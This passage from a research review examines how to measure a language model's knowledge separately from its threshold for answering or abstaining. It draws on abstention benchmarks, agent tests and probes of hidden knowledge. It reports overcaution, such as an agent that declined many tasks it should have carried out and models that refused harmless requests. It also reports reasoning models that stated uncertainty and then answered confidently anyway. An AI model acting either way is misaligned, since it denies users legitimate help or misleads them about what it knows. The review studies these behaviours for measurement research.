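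Moon removed the need to convert a penalty into a threshold. The prompts used the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which told the model, for example, to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that abstaining would count as 75% correct. The main experiment covered 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. Half of the prompts included the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". These are the average abstention rates on 500 factual questions:

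| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding one line about the form of the reply raised abstention by 71 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention. A tester who saw only the 91% abstention rate could easily conclude that the models were applying a strict threshold.

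A uniformly high abstention rate could still be correct if a model gave almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, so Moon also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in its answers stays the same, raising the threshold should never turn an abstention into an answer. Without the extra line, decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version of OLMo 3. Either these models weren't applying the threshold consistently, or the threshold changed their confidence.

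The models also responded weakly to the threshold when they didn't have to estimate their confidence. Moon showed them their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether they would give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The scale is demanding, since a model with the right threshold but a gradual response could score only 0.22. Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when those two had to estimate their own confidence, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

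Leading models respond more to the stated threshold. Four that Kalai and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, abstained more often as it rose. But according to the scores Moon quotes, all four did worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by abstaining on every question.

Moon also describes two related experiments. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not by the amount that would maximise their scores. Zong and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding abstention affected models' decisions far more than penalising errors did.

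### Why the results conflict

Models don't apply a stated threshold accurately in any of these studies, and the results conflict on whether stating a higher one makes models abstain more at all.

The need to convert a penalty into a threshold doesn't seem to explain why the results of RiskEval, which states only the penalty, differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues, who state the confidence level directly. Moon also stated the level directly, and the models still didn't abstain more as it rose. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, was also tested with point penalties. It should have answered less often as the threshold rose, but it answered more often under both wordings. It answered 21% of questions at a stated level of 50% and 38% at 75%. With penalties that implied thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%, it answered 40%, 42% and 46% of a smaller set.

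Converting confidence into a decision may still cause some of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that models chose better when asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate steps. In their fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues likewise prompted the model to estimate its confidence first and then compare it with the stated level.

Differences between models explain at most part of the conflict. Moon's main experiment used small models, and GPT-4o is presumably much larger. But RiskEval included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which barely responded, while Kumaran and colleagues got a clear response from another model in the DeepSeek-V3 family.

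The prompt's wording probably matters more, because it changed the result within a single model. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the same fourth-phase prompt as GPT-4o, it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%, and the level had no statistically significant effect. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a stated level of 100%. For the main experiment, they chose the paraphrase with which Gemma abstained on every question at that level.

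Gemma's published result therefore shows what it can do with a favourable prompt, not how it typically responds. But prompt selection can't explain the whole conflict, because DeepSeek and Qwen responded to the original wording.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. So few abstentions make it hard to locate where the curve crosses one half, but leaving the model out means their finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model covers only models that abstained fairly often.

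The form of the reply also differed. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention as a numbered option alongside the answers, and the model had to output only a number. The RiskEval prompt mentions abstention in the scoring rule, followed by "Provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried telling models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This changed little, but the prompt still asked for the best answer.

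Running both kinds of prompt on the same models and questions would show how much of the conflict comes from wording. The experiment would need to vary the reply format separately from how the prompt states the threshold, since Moon's results suggest that format can have the larger effect.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A tester or developer who needs a particular confidence threshold can apply it after the model answers. Moon forced the 12 small models to answer, asked each whether its answer was true, and used questions with known answers to convert the probability it gave to "true" into an estimated chance of being right. A program then kept only the answers whose estimated chance met the threshold, which was 46% of them at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

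At the 50% threshold, this method scored better than the models' own decisions with the extra line in all 12 cases. At higher thresholds the advantage was small or uncertain. The method also depends on having suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it kept too many wrong answers and, at the 75% threshold, scored worse than abstaining on every question.

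Training a model to follow confidence thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The model then answered 64% of questions when the threshold was 30%, 27% when it was 50%, and 5% when it was 75%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on. But when the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

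### What to report with a threshold

Because wording has such large effects, anyone who publishes a threshold should give the full prompt, including any warning, the requested reply format, and the consequence of abstaining. They should also give the results for other wordings they tried and for models they left out. For Gemma, the results from all 20 paraphrases show its usual behaviour better than the result from the best one.

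The report should include the penalty or confidence level stated in the prompt, or a note that there was none. GPT-4o's 77% comes from a prompt that gave a general warning to be careful but stated no penalty, so it doesn't predict what the model would do if a wrong answer lost three points.

The exact model version also matters, since post-training can change how readily a model abstains. Moon identifies the precise published weights of each model. Kumaran and colleagues identify their main model only as "gpt-4o", without a dated version.

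A report of a threshold should describe the confidence measure, including any rescaling. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 before computing confidence. If only two options had any real probability, a rescaled confidence of 77% would correspond to 99.3% before rescaling, so the same behaviour could be reported as a threshold of 77% or 99%. The report should also list any other predictors in the fit, give the steepness of the curve, and explain what counted as an abstention. At a stated threshold of 75%, Moon's language-model grader counted 20% of replies without the extra line as abstentions, while a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" counted 14%.

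## Testing whether knowledge and willingness to answer vary independently

Once a tester can measure knowledge and the threshold separately, they can check whether one depends on the other. People who call them "independent" may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

### Three meanings of independence

The weakest claim is that knowledge and the threshold are separate quantities by definition, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other. This follows from the formulas and needs no experiment. Models A and B both get 60 of 100 questions right when forced to answer but have different thresholds, while A and C have the same threshold but different knowledge. A score can still depend on both quantities, as plain accuracy does.

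A stronger claim is that knowledge and willingness to answer are uncorrelated across models, so how much a model knows doesn't help predict how cautious it is. Testing this requires measuring both in many models, with the same questions and prompts.

The result would be hard to interpret, because every released model reflects its developer's choices. Suppose one company trains its largest models to be cautious, for legal and medical work, and its small ones to answer freely. Its more knowledgeable models will be more cautious, even if nothing inside a model links knowledge to caution. A company with the reverse policy would produce the opposite correlation, and a sample that mixed the two might show none. With only 17 models, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.48 and 0.48. That range assumes the models are unrelated, but models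 from the same developer are related.

The strongest claim is that an intervention, such as a new prompt or further training, can change one quantity while the other stays fixed. To test this, researchers must measure both quantities before and after the intervention. Measuring knowledge requires a forced-answer run each time, because accuracy on attempted questions also rises when a model merely stops giving its least confident answers. Models A and B know equally much, but A gets 80% of its attempted questions right and B gets about 90%. If training had turned A into B, the higher accuracy could easily be mistaken for new knowledge.

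### Comparing agents that should sometimes stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same task with a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing tool or two contradictory records. The agent abstains by refusing or asking for clarification.

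Liu and colleagues treat abstaining as the positive response. A hit is an abstention on a task the agent should decline, and a false alarm is an abstention on a task it should carry out. A higher c therefore means the agent is more willing to act, whereas for models A to D, where the positive response was answering, it meant more caution. Switching between the two conventions reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

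The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published d′ and c:

| | d′ | c | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro abstains less than its predecessor on both kinds of task, which is consistent with a change in threshold. The 95% interval for the change in the threshold, c, is 0.14 to 0.41. But the interval for each model's discrimination, d′, is about half a unit wide, so a moderate change in discrimination could have gone undetected.

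Both d′ and c rose between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The rise in c may reflect GPT-5.5 getting better at recognising acceptable tasks, rather than OpenAI making it bolder, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when the curves move apart. Measured from the centre of the curve for tasks the agent should decline, the threshold moved by only about 0.14. The DeepSeek result doesn't have this ambiguity, because d′ hardly changed.

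Across all 17 models, the published values of d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold) have a correlation of −0.01. This is consistent with the two being unrelated, although a sample of 17 models leaves a wide margin of error. The correlation can't show whether knowledge is related to either one, because the benchmark doesn't measure knowledge separately.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Part of their evidence is that passing one version of a pair hardly predicts passing the other, with an average correlation within models of −0.10. But two opposing effects could produce this figure. When something about a pair makes a model readier to act, the model tends to pass the version it should carry out and fail the one where it should abstain, whereas when it understands a pair well, it tends to pass both. The share of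 should-act tasks that an agent passes is also a poor measure of knowledge, because an agent can fail them by abstaining too readily as well as by lacking knowledge.

### Do developers leave a mark on the threshold?

The average c is 0.20 for Anthropic's three models, 0.25 for six from OpenAI, 0.51 for six models with downloadable weights, and 0.70 for Google's two. Liu and colleagues consider the threshold's position the clearest difference between providers.

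The models do cluster by group, but not only in their thresholds. The four groups account for about 55% of the variance in c, compared with an average of 19% for random groups, and about 45% of the variance in d′. Within OpenAI's group alone, c ranges from 0.04 to 0.54, and the downloadable models come from five companies, including OpenAI.

Each group also ran in its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to the harness they had used for the downloadable models, its pass rate rose from 79% to 92% on the should-abstain tasks and fell from 76% to 70% on the should-act tasks. The move also changed which company served the model. GPT-5.5's pass rates barely changed when they moved it to the same harness.

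Training policy plausibly explains the clustering. Liu and colleagues note that one would expect the DeepSeek shift from training that rewards action. But the two DeepSeek generations differ in many ways besides the reward, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the reward's effect.

### Changing the prompt

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so it can't change what the model has stored. It can change what the model recalls, so a forced-answer run is still useful. Ling and colleagues included one and found that adding an "Unknown" option made models decline many true/false questions they would otherwise get right. Some of those abstentions were probably errors of logic, but the experiment is still direct evidence that willingness to answer can change while knowledge stays the same.

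*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* covers more models but studies a different kind of declining, the refusal of harmful requests. It tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Refusing counts as the response here, so a lower c means more refusals. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. At the average d′ of about 2.4, these values correspond to refusing roughly 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with the first kind of prompt, and 74% and 4% with the second.

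Discrimination (d′) changed less consistently than the threshold (c). d′ was 2.46 with prompts that prioritised answering and 2.25 with prompts that asked for evidence, but most other differences between prompt families were not statistically significant. The 0.21 difference in d′ is almost as large as the 0.25 difference in c, so the prompts did not always change the threshold much more than discrimination. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and had no significant effect on d′.

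The study didn't measure knowledge before or after. It infers discrimination from refusals, and acknowledges that this doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises a harmful request. It also counts clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all replies, as non-refusals. A prompt that turned refusals into questions would therefore appear to make the model more permissive.

*Represented but misread* found much the same in a task where models distinguish AI-written texts from human-written ones. Prompts meant to bias the models towards one answer mainly moved the threshold, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no condition pushed a model to the limit of its range, the threshold shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

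The instructions in the prompt seem to matter. Liu and colleagues added one of two instructions to their agents' prompts. The mild one allowed the agent to ask or decline if it couldn't complete the request correctly. The strong one listed what to check, including contradictions, missing details and substitute tools, and told the agent to stop if any check failed.

| | No added instruction | Mild | Strong |
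|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | d′ 1.49, c 0.85 | d′ 1.72, c 0.42 | d′ 1.90, c 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | d′ 1.32, c 0.76 | d′ 1.35, c 0.38 | d′ 1.80, c 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | d′ 1.73, c 0.01 | d′ 1.79, c −0.34 | d′ 1.77, c −0.65 |

Both instructions made all three models more cautious. The strong instruction also improved discrimination in two of them, presumably because it told them what to look for. Opus 4.7, which was already fairly cautious, became so cautious that it passed only 56% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 76%.

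### FlipAct: the same knowledge, opposite answers

Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a test in which the correct answer changes but the knowledge needed to find it stays the same. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. For example, a humidifier is a good choice in a very dry room and a bad one in a dangerously wet room, while the reverse is true of an industrial dehumidifier. All four questions require the same facts about what the tools do and what the rooms need.

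A rule scores each action by how much closer it brings the situation to normal, from −3 to +3. Dong and colleagues then fit a model's answers with

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, or how sharply the model's answers change with the score. The threshold τ is the score at which the fitted curve crosses one half. The correct threshold is zero, and a positive τ means the model is biased toward answering no.

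Dong and colleagues trained four models in two ways. In the first, they used activation steering to push a copy of the model towards saying yes, and trained the original to imitate the copy. In the second, they trained the model on the correct answers. They measured the results on questions that neither training had used:

| | Before | After imitating the steered copy | After training on correct answers |
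|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | a 0.47, τ 2.33 | a 0.55, τ −2.11 | a 1.09, τ −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | a 0.75, τ 1.88 | a 0.73, τ 0.86 | a 1.22, τ 0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | a 0.36, τ 2.17 | a 0.35, τ 0.30 | a 1.56, τ −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | a 0.59, τ 3.47 | a 0.42, τ 0.19 | a 1.16, τ 0.08 |

Imitating the steered copy lowered the threshold in all four models. Sensitivity showed no statistically significant change, but this doesn't prove that it stayed fixed. A stricter test ruled out changes in sensitivity larger than 0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but was inconclusive for the other two models. Training on correct answers both raised sensitivity and moved the threshold.

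Much of the threshold shift was a preference for the word "Yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the shift changed direction. But in the two models they checked, some of the effect carried over to two tests without yes/no answers, where the models became more willing to act than versions trained only to favour "Yes".

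FlipAct controls for knowledge by design but doesn't measure it separately. Dong and colleagues didn't ask the models before and after training what a humidifier does, so a change in sensitivity could come from knowing the facts better or using them better.

Their comparison of 44 open models also bears on whether knowledge and willingness are correlated. Sensitivity generally rises with size within a family, but models of the same size can have very different thresholds. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. In several families the threshold moves towards zero as models grow, partly because τ behaves like c divided by d′ and so shrinks when d′ rises. A model's threshold on FlipAct also has almost no correlation (−0.01) with its c on When2Call, the tool-use test on which gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini behaved in opposite ways. A model may therefore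 have no single level of willingness to compare with its knowledge.

### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. It tested them on questions with no definite answer, for instance because a detail is missing or a premise is false. On these questions, two reasoning models abstained about 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, but they were more accurate on answerable questions in mathematics and science. Letting a reasoning model think longer also tended to raise accuracy and lower abstention.

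The developer of the Tülu 3 models published a version after each stage of post-training, so researchers can measure the effect of each stage separately. The first two stages trained the models on example replies and then on comparisons between better and worse replies. These stages generally improved both accuracy and abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

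These results don't show whether the models became worse at recognising unanswerable questions or readier to answer them. *AbstentionBench* measured accuracy only on the questions the models answered, and it didn't force them to answer the others. It found that the models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, which suggests that their threshold for answering fell.

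Later work has confirmed the problem but also shown that reasoning training doesn't have to cause it. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions in six model families. The reasoning versions were again weaker at abstaining relative to answering. The researchers then trained four reasoning models with a reward that penalises any reasoning after the model has established whether information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved both abstention and accuracy on answerable questions in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prompting for more reasoning doesn't seem to help. It made larger models worse at abstaining in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't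 Know"* (2025), which tests questions about a robot's surroundings.

### Training on a single example

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed when reasoning models abstain by training them on one problem. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call at a rate that drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but it leaves out the initial rate. The model writes 32 replies without special instructions. A frozen copy, which has an instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable, assigns its own probabilities to each next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. After ten rounds of this, Li and Gu tested the models without the instruction on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions:

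| | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 90.6% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| Answerable, abstained | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 47.0% | 86.1% | 47.8% | 85.9% |

The percentages imply that the threshold changed while sensitivity stayed almost the same. With abstaining counted as the response, Qwen3-4B's sensitivity (d′) goes from 2.90 to 2.91 and its threshold (c) from 1.52 to 0.37. Qwen3-8B's d′ goes from 2.92 to 2.98. The starting values are uncertain because neither model initially abstained on any answerable question. A single such abstention would have lowered Qwen3-4B's initial d′ to about 2.55.

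Li and Gu's results approximate a forced-answer test, although they didn't run one. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered every answerable question, so its accuracy of 90.6% is also its forced-answer accuracy. After training, it abstained on 3.2% of them, so its forced-answer accuracy would be between 87.1% and 90.3%, depending on how many of those it would have got right. Its ability to solve the problems therefore fell by 0.3 to 3.5 points, while its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 39 points.

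Two further results suggest that the model could already recognise missing information. Li and Gu trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the original model's activations. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost equally well before and after the model's training, with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.955. But among the unanswerable questions where the model's reasoning identified the missing information, the share it answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. Abstention didn't improve when Li and Gu instead trained the model on a version of the problem with the missing rate restored.

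As a side effect, the method made models abstain more on difficult but answerable science questions as training went on. Li and Gu say that gaps in knowledge resemble missing premises in such questions. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained much less from the method than the larger ones.

### The case against independence

One objection to treating knowledge and willingness to answer as independent is that willingness depends on confidence, which depends partly on knowledge. If a well-calibrated model answers whenever it is at least 75% sure, learning more facts will make it answer more questions. Its abstention rate is therefore not independent of its knowledge, and it would be worrying if it were. But the 75% threshold may or may not change as the model learns. Confidence also depends on more than knowledge of a given question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models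 use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, confidence still predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for how often the model got each question right when they shuffled the options.

A more awkward problem is that the questions a model can't answer change as it learns. Suppose model A used to get 40 questions wrong when forced to answer, and it learns the answers to 20 of them, all questions on which it used to abstain. It still answers 80% of the questions it gets right. Of the 20 it still gets wrong, it answers the same 12 as before, so F rises from 30% to 60%. Its d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.59 and its c from −0.16 to −0.55. The model now looks more willing to answer and worse at recognising its errors, though its behaviour on every question it still gets wrong is unchanged. The same effect makes it hard to compare hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. A tester can avoid this problem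 by comparing the two versions only on questions that both get wrong when forced to answer and questions that both get right.

Training may also change knowledge, discrimination and the threshold at once, as training on correct answers did in FlipAct. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that training for accuracy consistently raised accuracy but had mixed effects on AUC. Training a model to abstain can deliberately make its willingness to answer depend on its knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes how developers often sort questions by whether the model can answer them, then train it to answer those it can and abstain on the others. This can leave the model too cautious or too willing to answer.

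### What the evidence supports

Knowledge and the threshold for answering are separate by definition, as long as the tester measures knowledge by requiring an answer to every question and measures the threshold as a level of confidence. Abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions don't measure either one separately, because each depends on both knowledge and the threshold.

There is good evidence that willingness to answer can change while knowledge stays nearly fixed. The evidence is strongest when the weights don't change and the model is also forced to answer the same questions, as in Ling and colleagues' experiment. Li and Gu's results extend this finding to light training, but only for questions with missing information. Discrimination is less stable, so testers should remeasure it after every prompt change.

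None of these experiments shows the reverse, that a model can learn more without its threshold changing. Cacioli's temperature changes don't show it either, because they didn't alter what the models had stored. A direct test would teach a model the answers to half of a set of questions it gets wrong, then check whether it had become more willing to answer the other half. The prompts would have to stay the same, and forced-answer runs before and after the teaching would confirm that the model's knowledge of the second half hadn't changed.

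It is still unclear whether knowledge and caution are correlated across models. AgentAbstain compares the threshold with discrimination rather than knowledge, and FlipAct suggests that the answer could depend on which task is used to measure the threshold. A larger sample would give a more precise correlation, but only for the models that developers chose to build.

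## Looking for knowledge inside the model that its answers do not show

A forced-answer test can reveal only answers that the model can produce. If a model has to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk and replies "Blur", the test counts it as not knowing. The model's activations may still contain information that favours Oasis over Blur, and researchers use probes to look for it.

### How a probe works

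In this research, a probe usually predicts whether an answer is correct from the activations the model computes while processing it. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, let the model answer them, and label each reply right or wrong.
2. Run each question and reply through the model and save the activations at one layer and one token. The result is a list of several thousand numbers, h.
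3. Find weights w and a constant b that make P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its own weight and adding up the results. The model itself doesn't change.
4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that works best on a separate set of questions.
5. Test the finished probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps, usually by its AUC.

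How well a probe predicts whether an answer is correct depends heavily on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", in which only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. When the researchers probed Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself. A score based on the logits of the answer's tokens reached 0.75. The study left out questions that the model declined, so these figures concern its wrong answers and not its abstentions.

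### Why telling true from false is not enough

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score. This score, P(True), comes from the model's output and needs no probe, but later studies often compare probes with it.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding what a model knows from its activations. Without using labels, it searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the models to give wrong answers.

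Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on labelled examples. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of true/false statements linearly, with a single direction separating true from false. Orgad and colleagues doubt that one such direction works for every task. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat a logit-based score unless the two tasks required similar skills.

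A probe can separate true answers from false ones without using any information about the answers themselves. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones, and a probe detects only whether a question is easy. Its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.90, even though it gives every possible answer to a question the same score. Real probes pick up something like this. Orgad and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.76 when applied at the end of the question, before the model had written any answer.

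Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations early in a model's reasoning. These activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Orgad and colleagues made such a comparison by letting the probe choose among 30 answers a model had given to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of trivia questions. In one of those groups, the model gave the same wrong answer to each question at least half the time and the right answer at least once. Part of the gain there comes from how the group was selected, because choosing the most frequent answer almost always fails on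 such questions.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the comparison within a question into a definition of knowledge. They point out that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one, so they ask how well a score ranks all the plausible answers. They pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and calculate

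K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A tie counts as a failure. (This K is not the K in the earlier formulas, which stands for forced accuracy.) K is much like AUC, except that it compares only answers to the same question. A score that reflects only question difficulty would produce nothing but ties and get a K of zero.

The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

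Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for six candidate answers from Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalized probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
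| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so three pairs are ordered correctly. Length normalization, which removes the penalty on longer answers, moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and leaves two pairs ordered correctly.

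P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above three of the four wrong answers and level with the fourth, "BMW Group". It scores "Volvo" above two, so it puts the correct answer first in five of the eight pairs of correct and wrong answers. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores are low. It gives "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8.0%, only slightly more than the 6.5% it gives "BMW Group". A program that accepted only answers the probe rated above 50% would reject all six. A K of 1 therefore means only that the right answers rank above the wrong ones, not that anything in the model marks them as certain.

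### Testing three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one correct answer.

For every question, the researchers took the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, plus 1,000 random samples. If the reference answer was not among them, which happened for 64% of questions, they added it. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, then labelled each candidate right or wrong. People checked 1,080 of these labels, and the researchers used the results to estimate that the labelling is more than 99% accurate. Matching the text alone would have missed 60–81% of the correct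 answers, depending on the relation.

They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct. Any scoring method would be perfect on those questions, so keeping them would have somewhat narrowed the gap between internal and external scores.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, the positive example was the right answer and the negative example was a wrong answer that the model gave at a high temperature. In ordinary training data, most right answers come from questions where the model knows the answer and most wrong ones from questions where it doesn't, so a probe might learn to recognise known questions instead of correct answers. If researchers write the wrong answers themselves, the model may assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect only that.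 Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether either problem would have occurred here.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score throughout, so the models could often identify a correct answer that they were unlikely to write. Llama's gap was small because its P(True) was comparatively good.

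For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% under the stricter requirement that no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

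A thousand attempts don't prove that the model would never give the answer. An answer with a 0.1% probability per attempt has a 37% chance of not appearing in all thousand. At 0.3% per attempt, that chance falls to 5%, so an answer that never appears is almost certainly very rare.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer to each question:

| Answer chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
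|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Any correct sample, chosen by a perfect judge | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

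Using the probe to choose among the models' candidate answers raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over ordinary answering. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised it by another 8.3 points, but this requires already knowing the answer. The models produced at least one correct answer to 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked a correct one for only a little over half of those.

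Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet the probe improved its accuracy the least. K counts every pair, so it rises when a correct answer moves from hundredth place to tenth, but accuracy improves only if the answer reaches first place. A large relative gap in K is therefore a poor guide to how many more questions a model could answer.

Other researchers find that activations add less. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.06 over output-based signals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model need not represent whether its answers are correct.

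### Unable to recall or unwilling to answer

Even taken at face value, these results don't show that models are unwilling to assert what they know. When Gemma fails to answer "Volvo Buses", it gives "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none, so it is failing to recall the answer rather than withholding it.

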